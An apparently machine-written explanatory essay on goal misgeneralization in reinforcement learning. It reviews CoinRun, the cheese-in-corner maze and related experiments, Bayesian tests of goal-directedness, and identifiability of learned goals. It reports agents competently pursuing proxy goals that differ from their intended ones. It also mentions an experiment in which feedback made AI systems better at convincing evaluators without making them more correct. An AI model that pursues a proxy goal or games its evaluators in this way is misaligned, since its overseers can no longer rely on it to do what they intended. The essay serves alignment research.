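# Whether misgeneralizing reinforcement learning agents pursue the same proxy across many distribution shifts

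## What goal misgeneralization is and what the question asks

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts on the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

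The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, yet when the coin was moved, it still played well and went to the end of the level. It may have been heading for the end itself, for the wall there, or simply rightward. It may also have had no target, only learned responses to what was on the screen that happened to move it to the right. Moving the coin doesn't show which explanation is correct, because everything else about the level stayed as it had been in training. Most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization likewise change only one feature. The question here is whether the same agent keeps pursuing the same proxy when other features change too.

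### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels of the screen) and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on its observations, and in all the cases below the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run through a level. In CoinRun, it ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or runs out of time.

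Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent therefore earns a higher discounted return by finishing sooner, even if its only reward comes at the end of the episode.

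Many of the agents in this literature were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and updating the network on that experience. A clipping rule removes the incentive to make any action much more or much less likely in a single update. An actor chooses the actions, a critic estimates the expected return from each state, and actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. The actor and critic can go wrong separately, as Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun, where the two had learned different proxies.

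Reward affects the network only during training. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and nothing on the CoinRun agent's screen indicates that running past the coin is a mistake. When we say such an agent has a goal, we are describing a pattern in its behavior.

CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, meaning a program builds each one from random numbers, to stop agents from memorizing them. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the OpenAI post that introduced the game, reports that agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, doing well on levels they knew and worse on new ones. Training on more levels fixes the overfitting but not the problem with the coin, because the generator varies the layout and obstacles but always puts the coin at the end. Moving the coin after training therefore creates a distribution shift, a difference between the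 training and test environments.

### Three ways to fail

An agent can do badly after a distribution shift because it no longer acts competently, for example by getting stuck or dying. This is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy that was correlated with the intended goal in training, as reaching the end of the level was with getting the coin. The distinction predates the term "goal misgeneralization". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) credits it to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called the incompetent failures benign and the competent ones malign.

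The same agent can look goal-directed under one distribution shift and broken under another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D landscape that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, avoiding obstacles but repeatedly losing reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than a random policy. A conclusion drawn from either test alone would have been wrong about the other.

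Neither failure involves a mistake in the reward. Reward misspecification is the problem in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, mention an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward does something unwanted and scores highly on that reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

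Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from a flawed reward, because the difference depends on what the reward would have been in situations that training hardly covered. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If training contained few harmful requests, the model may have learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was flawed. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

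### Levels that separate proxy from intended goal

Training can correct a proxy only in levels where pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The cheese is the intended goal and the corner is the proxy. While the cheese lies in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so a policy that always heads for the corner earns the maximum reward and training cannot correct it. When the cheese is elsewhere, the maze becomes a distinguishing level, meaning a level where pursuing the proxy earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. The policy's shortfall, which is the best achievable return minus the return it gets, is called its regret.

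The definition is a little less clear when an agent pursuing the proxy can reach the intended goal by luck. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse may run into it or miss it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count such a level as distinguishing, since at least one way of pursuing the proxy perfectly does badly there. Similarly, in CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will still hit it now and then.

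The share of distinguishing levels in training, α, limits how much average return a policy can lose by pursuing the proxy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level then loses at most 0.01 of return on average, so a training run that ends slightly short of the optimum may well produce such a policy.

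When many features coincide in training, a test that changes one of them can distinguish only some of the goals an agent might have learned. Placing the coin halfway along a CoinRun level can show whether an agent heads for the coin or the right-hand end, but not whether it heads for the right-hand end or the wall that stands there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that heading for the wall would also explain what they saw. Only further experiments, with other changes to the level, favoured "move right".

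### One proxy, several goals, or habits

After an agent fails once as the CoinRun agent did, what it does next depends on what it learned, and there are at least three accounts of what that was.

The simplest possibility is that the agent pursues one stable proxy. An agent that heads for the right-hand end of the level should still do so when the coin is moved, when the background art also changes, and when the starting position changes too. If it fails to get there, the cause should be a lack of skill. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, express this kind of stability numerically. They train agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then place two objects in a maze and record which one the agent reaches first. If every object has a fixed score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one over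 the other, then some preferences can be calculated from others. An agent that prefers A to B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1), and B to C three times in four, must prefer A to C nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1). Nothing in training enforces this consistency, because each training maze has only one goal object, and Brown and Young remark that one might naively expect erratic behaviour. A stable ranking is a weaker condition than a single proxy, since several objects can score well, but it still makes it possible to predict the agent's other choices from a few.

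The agent may instead have several goals, and features of the situation determine which one guides it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. A few distances helped predict which, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes split. Mini and colleagues argue that the choice is not random because it can be predicted from the maze, and they conclude that the network has context-dependent goals. If so, a second distribution shift may switch the agent's destination and a third may switch it back, but the agent should stay competent throughout, and anyone who knows the deciding feature should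 be able to predict the switch.

Their argument counts against the agent choosing at random, but it is weaker evidence for two separate goals. An agent with one fixed scale of values, which values both the cheese and the corner but values each less the farther away it is, would also take the cheese when it is close and pass it up when it is far away. Whether to call that one goal or two is partly a matter of description, since both descriptions predict much the same behavior in a new maze.

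A local habit, by contrast, is a response tied to particular observations that serves no goal the agent holds across situations, like flipping the light switch on leaving a room without checking whether the light is on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) make this comparison in *Bad Habits* and show how such habits arise. Their agent sees a green or a purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end, which seems to require remembering the signal. But once the agent has learned to take one path after green and another after purple, its position already shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, the agent slips from one path to the other and its returns drop, because it can no longer choose the correct goal. The agent's own routine created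 this misleading correlation, whereas Langosco and colleagues planted theirs with the coin.

This failure looks much like goal misgeneralization from the outside, because the agent can walk competently to the wrong goal. But the agent does not prefer any colour, and only further changes to the environment would reveal this. As more features change, an agent that acts from habit meets fewer of the observations its habits depend on, so its behaviour should become inconsistent. It might go to one target in one environment, go to a different target in another, and get stuck in a third. Changes that are irrelevant to any plausible goal should also affect its behaviour, and the effect of two changes together need not follow from the effect of each alone.

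The accounts overlap. A large enough set of habits amounts to a proxy in every level where they all lead the agent rightward. An agent can also behave consistently under one kind of change and erratically under another, as the sphere-visiting agent did when its view was turned upside down. The evidence can therefore show how far a pattern of behavior extends, which a test that changes only one feature cannot do, but it does not fully establish what the network contains.

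### How firmly would the agent have held the proxy?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. One reading is that the agent's preference for the proxy, "go right", was always weak. On this view, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward when the coin was always at the end, so the network learned whichever was easier, and a slight penalty for going right was enough to make it learn to get the coin instead.

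That reading may be too quick. Two per cent of a long training run is a lot of experience. OpenAI's largest CoinRun run covered roughly 2 million distinct levels, and 2% of that would be 40,000. The varied levels were also part of the training mix, so the experiment shows that they can prevent a proxy from forming, not that they can dislodge one that has already formed. The agent might also have learned to fetch the coin in the situations that the varied levels covered while keeping the old behaviour elsewhere. Nor does the result carry over neatly to other environments. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region of the maze in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

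### Why the answer matters

If an agent has a stable proxy, someone who has identified it can predict where the agent will go in an untried level and can build training levels that penalize the proxy. A stable proxy also makes the agent more dangerous, because the agent uses all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. The agent that followed the anti-expert, for example, would have done better by moving at random. If an agent relies on habits instead, its accidents are harder to foresee, and each habit may need its own training levels.

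Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide a model's errors into bias, which they equate with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. In the models they tested, all from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned and acted. They expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure variance across repeated attempts at the same task. A policy could behave identically on every attempt at a given level and still follow a different habit in each level, so consistency in their sense does not prove that the policy has a stable proxy.

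The answer also affects the choice of remedy. Bengio and colleagues list more diverse training environments among the promising directions against misalignment. Shah and colleagues agree, but add that developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. How hard that is depends on what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for someone to estimate that fraction.

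## What one changed feature can and cannot reveal

Concluding that the CoinRun agent is trying to go right involves two claims: that it is pursuing a goal at all, and that the goal is "go right". Moving the coin can give good evidence for the first claim, but much weaker evidence for the second.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues state both claims in terms of probability, using a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) introduced in *Agents and Devices*. The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can describe the same system mechanically or as if it had beliefs and goals, and that one description is often far more useful. Newton's laws predict the motion of a falling stone better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is also purely reactive, but a mechanical description of it is a huge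 list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent to the extent that a goal explains its behaviour, and a device to the extent that a rule from inputs to outputs does.

The comparison starts from a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did in one run. The researcher lists the reward functions R that the system might be pursuing, gives each a prior probability, and works out how probable the trajectory would be under each. The weighted sum measures how well "it is an agent" explains the run:

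P(τ | agent) = Σ_R P(R) · P(τ | R)

A second sum does the same for a list of devices d:

P(τ | device) = Σ_d P(d) · P(τ | d)

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with these two sums. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the test environment and if, on average over its trajectories there, the agent sum is larger than the device sum. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal after the run:

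P(R | τ) ∝ P(R) · P(τ | R)

Calculating P(τ | R) requires a model of how a system with goal R would act. Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step it takes one of the best actions for R with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over all values of ε, so they don't have to decide beforehand how competent the system is. If a run takes 20 steps and each is the only best move towards a certain square, the average probability of the run is 1/21. A system that picked among four moves at random would produce the same run about once in a trillion tries. Even after the prior is divided among several hundred possible target squares, a single efficient walk is strong evidence of a goal.

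### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories scripted to match each kind of behaviour rather than a trained network. In the "misgeneralizing" script, the agent starts at a random square and takes the shortest path to where the goal used to be. In the "capability failure" script, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the one path it has memorized, which it then follows. The possible goals were every accessible square plus the intended goal, all with equal prior probability.

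| Scripted behaviour | −log P(τ given agent) | −log P(τ given device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99.9% |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Robust (reaches the goal wherever it is) | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |

Lower numbers mean a better explanation. The misgeneralizing run scores 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which makes it about eight million times as probable for an agent. The capability failure is better explained as a device, but only by a factor of about 20. The misgeneralizing and robust scripts both count as agents and can be distinguished only by their reward.

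This checks clear cases, since the scripts were written to fit the categories. The result also depends on which devices are on the list. The devices here react only to whether the next cell in the direction of their last move is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. A device that followed a lookup table of habits, with the right next step for every square, would take the same shortest path as the misgeneralizing script and get the same score as an agent.

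For the question of whether an agent keeps the same proxy, the definition has a larger gap. It scores each trajectory separately, so a policy could head for the wall in one level and for the rightmost point in the next and still count as misgeneralizing in both. Testing for a stable goal means asking whether one R explains all the runs together. For two runs, the hypothesis of a single goal has the probability

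Σ_R P(R) · P(τ₁ | R) · P(τ₂ | R)

while the hypothesis that the agent draws a new goal for each run has the product of two separate sums. Take four equally likely goals, an agent that makes no mistakes, and levels in which each goal leads to a different place. If the agent pursues the same goal twice, the single-goal hypothesis gives 1/4 and the other gives 1/16. If it pursues two different goals, the single-goal hypothesis gives zero.

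An agent that changes its goal within a run can also be misclassified. Orseau and colleagues scripted a triangle that heads for one coloured balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. When their model allowed an agent to change goals, the run scored 30.3 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, where a lower score means a better fit. When the model required a single goal, the agent score rose to 92.1, making the device the better explanation. Langosco and colleagues didn't allow for goal changes in their check, so they could mistake a policy that changed goals halfway for a capability failure.

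They also name two practical limits of their definition. It is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, they watched the agents and proposed a goal that fitted their behavior, without computing the sums. Later work has tried to measure goal-directedness on a larger scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) moves beyond small gridworlds, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers algorithms that may scale to deep networks. But the latter measures how far a system can be seen as pursuing any goal at all, and leaves identifying the goal to other methods.

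### Goals that stay tied

Suppose that four cues coincide in every training level: the coin, the end wall, the rightmost point, and the point farthest from the start. The agent is equally likely to follow each one, and it reaches the cue it follows nine times in ten. A researcher then moves only the coin, and the agent goes to where the coin used to be. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it follows the coin falls from 25% to about 4%, and the probability for each of the other three cues rises to about 32%. After ten such levels with the same result, the coin's probability is below one in a billion and the others are at about one third each. More levels of the same kind would not distinguish between those three, because they still coincide.

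The three remaining cues lie in the same place, so any given run is equally probable under each of them. Equal likelihoods cancel in the formula for P(R | τ), leaving the ratio between any two of these goals as it was in the prior. If the researcher initially thought "rightmost point" twice as likely as "end wall", it would still be twice as likely after the runs. The difficulty of choosing a prior matters here because the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of goals that the levels do not separate. A cue left off the list gets zero probability, however well it fits the runs.

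The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent should do, so experiments don't need to detect it. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In the paper's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Any number of runs through the original maze can fail to distinguish these possibilities. Mazes with different walls reveal that the agent also cares about y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11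 steps away and y is at most 4.

Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. From a single maze, even their best estimate of the rewards was off by more than 5. If the experimenter can redesign the environment freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each round of comparisons can halve the candidates for the best state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that, in its setting, identifying the reward takes at least two environments that differ enough.

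These results are encouraging, but they assume that the observed agent maximizes the same reward in every environment, which is exactly what is in doubt for a trained network. The methods can find a stable goal if there is one, and they can show that the assumption is false if no meaningful reward function fits all the runs. With only one or two kinds of change, however, some reward function will usually fit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: a finite set of behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that agree on everything tested.

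### What the ambiguity proves about training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the ambiguity an observer faces affects training in the same way. The paper is mainly about getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to any training objective.

A training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal U and another goal Ũ if both goals have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Ũ is substantially divergent if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level comes close to meeting both conditions.

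According to the lemma, if training may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then training may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for U there, and training may output it. On the distribution where the goals diverge, it still pursues Ũ competently but does very badly on U.

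The lemma relies heavily on the premise that training may output *any* optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues call such training indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce either of two agents. Real training has inductive biases, which means that the network and the algorithm reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or to yield reward more often. If a bias favoured the coin, training in an ambiguous environment could still produce an agent that fetches it. The lemma rules out a guarantee of the intended behaviour, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular network will go wrong.

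The lemma from Friedl and colleagues is not evidence that agents pursue a single proxy, because the agent in its proof was built to have one stable goal. Their training condition restricts the agent's behaviour only on the training distributions. An agent that followed the coin in one new environment, the wall in a second and no goal in a third would also meet it. The lemma also requires the two goals to agree completely in training, so it no longer applies once even a few levels separate the coin from the end and the optimal policies differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover that case with a theorem about rare distinguishing levels, which likewise shows only that misgeneralization is possible.

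An agent's beliefs add a further ambiguity. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent that acts on an internal model of the world. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two world models fit everything the AI has seen and done but imply opposite treatment choices, so the observer can't rule out either choice even when the AI's goal is known. If the AI has instead learned a proxy with no known link to the observed reward, its past behaviour puts no limits on what it will prefer. A known correlation between the proxy and the reward narrows the range, and so do observations in several environments. In CoinRun, an agent might have the coin as its goal but fail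 to recognize it away from the end wall. Moving the coin would not distinguish that agent from one whose goal never involved coins.

### Four cues, seven tests

A better experiment splits the four cues between two places and records where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they let the agent walk through the end wall, which separated the wall from the space to its right. Ignoring which place is which, there are seven possible splits. Four set one cue against three, and three set two against two.

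If the agent follows exactly one cue, two tests are enough to identify it. In the first level, the coin and the wall are at A, and the rightmost and farthest points are at B. In the second, the coin and the rightmost point are at A, and the wall and the farthest point are at B. An agent that follows the coin goes to A twice, and one that follows the farthest point goes to B twice. An agent that follows the wall goes to A and then B, and one that follows the rightmost point goes to B and then A.

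The weakness of this design is that each of its four possible results is interpreted as following a cue, so even an agent that chose randomly at every fork would appear to follow one. The table shows what several agents would do in all seven tests. The "weighted" agent adds up the cues at each place, counting the rightmost point double, and goes where the total is higher. The "switching" agent follows the coin in short levels and the rightmost point in long ones. The last column shows one example of what habits might produce.

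| Cues at A | Cues at B | One proxy (rightmost) | Weighted | Switching, short level | Switching, long level | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | wall, rightmost, farthest | B | B | A | B | A |
| wall | coin, rightmost, farthest | B | B | B | B | B |
| rightmost | coin, wall, farthest | A | B | B | A | stuck |
| farthest | coin, wall, rightmost | B | B | B | B | A |
| coin, wall | rightmost, farthest | B | B | A | B | B |
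| coin, rightmost | wall, farthest | A | A | A | A | B |
| coin, farthest | wall, rightmost | B | B | A | B | A |

In the two tests described above, the weighted agent goes to B and then A, exactly like the agent with one proxy. The agents differ in only one row of the table, where the rightmost point, the weighted agent's strongest cue, conflicts with all the others. Someone who skipped that test would predict the wrong destination for the weighted agent in levels with the same conflict. With other weights, a different row would distinguish the agents, so all seven rows are informative.

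The seven tests can also produce results that no fixed set of positive weights explains. If the agent always reaches one of the places, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of choice. Ignoring ties, only 4 of them fit an agent that follows a single cue, and 8 more fit an agent that weighs several cues. An agent that chose at random would therefore match some set of weights about 9% of the time, whereas with two tests it would always match a single cue. The example agent that acts on habits doesn't match any set of weights. It gets stuck in one test, and it goes to the coin when the coin is alone but not when the wall is there too, although adding a cue to a place should never make that place less attractive.

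An agent with context-dependent goals can produce the same contradiction. If the first test uses a short level and the fifth a long one, this agent also follows the coin alone in the first, then goes against the coin and the wall together in the fifth. Running all seven tests in short levels and again in long ones would resolve the contradiction, because the agent would consistently follow one cue within each set. If the agent is acting on habits, the results may not divide this way. But a researcher who checks enough features of the levels will find one that sorts seven results neatly by chance, so the researcher also needs to check whether that feature predicts the agent's choices in new levels.

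Two difficulties would remain in practice. An agent that dislikes distance will seem to dislike the farthest-point cue, because the farthest point is always a longer walk, so the researcher would have to vary how much farther it is. The list of cues may also be incomplete, and the number of possible tests grows quickly as cues are added. With ten cues, four well-chosen tests can identify the one an agent follows, provided it follows only one. Without that assumption, there are 511 ways to split the cues between two places, not counting changes of context.

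## Demonstrations that change one feature

Published demonstrations include far fewer tests than that. The best known come from Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade-style games, and then tested them on levels with one feature changed. Their standard training run used PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The networks received one frame at a time and had no memory, so each move could depend only on what was on the screen at that moment.

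The researchers later made a second change to CoinRun deliberately, and the agent in a game with keys and chests encountered a second change by accident. These second changes are more informative about what the agents had learned than the failures that made the experiments famous.

### Coins collected by accident

OpenAI designed CoinRun with the coin on the far right, so Langosco and colleagues could train their agent on the standard levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it.

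Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with the same amount of training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some while moving right, so this figure means little without a comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote a crude policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. They also trained agents with their own method, ACE, which uses unrewarded frames from the new levels to generate two reward functions that both fit the original training. Here the two amounted to "go right" and "get the coin". One ACE agent pursued the average of the two. After a person picked the correct reward function, another agent pursued only the coin.

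| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude rightward policy | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent pursuing the coin | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the crude policy by 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on that difference is only about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent has simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would let it survive longer and pass more of the places where a coin might be.

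That is plausible, but the coin counts don't establish it. Even the agent that pursued the coin missed it in more than a quarter of levels, which leaves only about 16 points between crude running and deliberate coin collecting. The standard agent's lead over crude running is a little over a fifth of that range. An agent that deliberately collected the coin in a fifth of the levels and ran crudely to the right in the others would score about the same as one that ran skilfully and ignored coins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also watched the standard agent play. It kept moving right past coins, and in one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

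The high baseline also makes the formal definition of goal misgeneralization hard to apply. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never specify what counts as low reward. Whether 59% is low depends on whether one compares it with an ideal player's 100% or the best agent's 72% in the table.

### The invisible coin

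A cleaner comparison is with an equally skilled agent that can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would collect the coin by accident, and used this as the baseline for a "fully misgeneralizing" agent. Even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the real agent ran past it slightly less often than this baseline.

Shah and colleagues got a different result when they trained their own CoinRun agents and made the coin invisible at test time. Over 10 training seeds and 1,000 episodes, the agents earned nearly the same rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit the coin only by chance. These agents differed from the originals in several ways, including a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory.

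Skill could account for the original gap if the baseline policy died or got stuck more often than the trained agent, as the crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues probably did. If the two were equally skilled, seeing the coin must have changed what the agent did. The agent may have had a weak preference for coins alongside a strong one for going right, like the weighted agent in the seven tests above. Or the coin may have triggered moves that the agent had learned for the end of a level, because in training a coin on the screen always meant that the end was close. Those moves would sometimes pick up a coin in the middle of a level. Langosco and colleagues counted a level as misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin *and* reached the end, so an agent that died more often with a coin in view would also seem to misgeneralize less.

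No published work on these agents shows which explanation is correct. Shah and colleagues' result makes a general attraction to coins less likely, but it comes from different networks, and a weak side preference could vary between training runs.

### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. If it had even a 2.6% chance of stopping there on each attempt, the probability of it passing through all 114 times would be only about 5%.

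In a typical episode, however, the critic (the part of the network that estimates future reward) gave its highest estimate at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that acted to maximize this estimate would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The researchers also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

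They then traced which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin did stand out occasionally, and they caution that the coin may still matter somewhat. The two methods' results are compatible if the critic reacts to the coin in some images and the effect disappears in the average.

The actor and critic share most of their visual processing, a stack of convolutional layers, and differ only in the layers on top. Training this single network on one reward in one game produced an actor that goes right and a critic that responds to the wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's rule as an unreliable proxy for the critic's unreliable proxy. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

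The critic may not have a goal, however. It predicts reward, and in training an image of the end wall meant that 10 points were a few steps away. Its high estimate at the wall could just be the same prediction applied to levels where it no longer holds. Only the actor chooses moves, so the critic's predictions don't affect behaviour after training ends. They would affect it again if training resumed, because PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

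The permeable wall is strong evidence against "reach the wall" as the agent's proxy, but weaker evidence that the agent has any destination. During training, no agent could get past the wall, and the episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so it never had a reason to learn when to stop. An agent trying to get as far right as possible would go through the wall 114 times out of 114, but so would an agent with a habit of pressing right whenever nothing is in the way. The agent that jumped endlessly against a solid wall also fits both descriptions.

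A better test would be a level where an obstacle blocks the way right and the agent must first go a long way left to get around it. An agent heading for a destination should take the detour, while one with only a habit of moving right would keep pushing against the obstacle. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left, would then show whether the destination is the end of the level or the right-hand side. Langosco and colleagues report neither test in CoinRun, but their maze agents routinely had to make detours.

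### The corner maze

The maze experiment comes from a proposal Evan Hubinger made in September 2019. He suggested training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that navigated the larger maze to the arrow instead of the exit would have kept its ability to solve mazes but pursued the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues replaced the arrow with cheese, which they kept in the top right corner during training. When they placed the cheese at random during testing, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Their intended goal was the object and the proxy was the location, the reverse of Hubinger's version, in which the intended goal was the exit and the proxy was the arrow. An agent that always heads for the location would therefore pass Hubinger's test and fail theirs while behaving the same way in both.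 Its behaviour counts as misgeneralization when it doesn't match what the designers wanted, whether or not the agent's own target is stable.

The maze is better evidence on that question than CoinRun. Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes and leaves exactly one route between any two squares. The route to the corner is different in every maze and often leads away from the corner for a while, so an agent that only pressed up and right would soon hit a dead end. An agent that reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen must be using the layout of the walls to choose its turns, and it is hard to describe how it chooses them without mentioning the corner.

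The same algorithm creates only one route to each square, so the paths to the cheese and to the corner overlap until a single junction. The agent's moves before that junction fit both goals, so each maze provides only one choice between them. Summarizing many such choices can also hide a pattern, and Mini and colleagues later found that the agent still went to the cheese in some mazes. Moving the cheese also cannot show whether the agent's target is the corner of the maze or the corner of the picture.

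Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from scratch with the cheese in the top left corner. Their agents saw a 15-by-15 grid of simple markers for objects such as walls and cheese, instead of the coloured pixels the earlier agents saw. Agents trained only with the cheese in the corner failed in the same way. They did well when the researchers scored them on reaching the corner instead, which confirms that they had kept their skill. The failure evidently doesn't depend on one game's graphics or on a bias toward the right-hand side.

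These agents were newly trained, though, so the experiment shows that a similar proxy can arise again, not whether any one agent would keep its proxy across several changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closer to testing a single agent thoroughly by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and placing the cheese at 122 positions. Some of their policies collected the cheese at some positions and missed it at others, which a test on a single level would not have revealed.

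### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the third experiment in the same month as Hubinger. An agent moves through a maze with keys and chests, picks up every key it touches, and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Barnett suggested making keys scarce in training and plentiful at test time, by analogy with the human appetite for calories, which evolved when food was scarce and persists now that food is plentiful.

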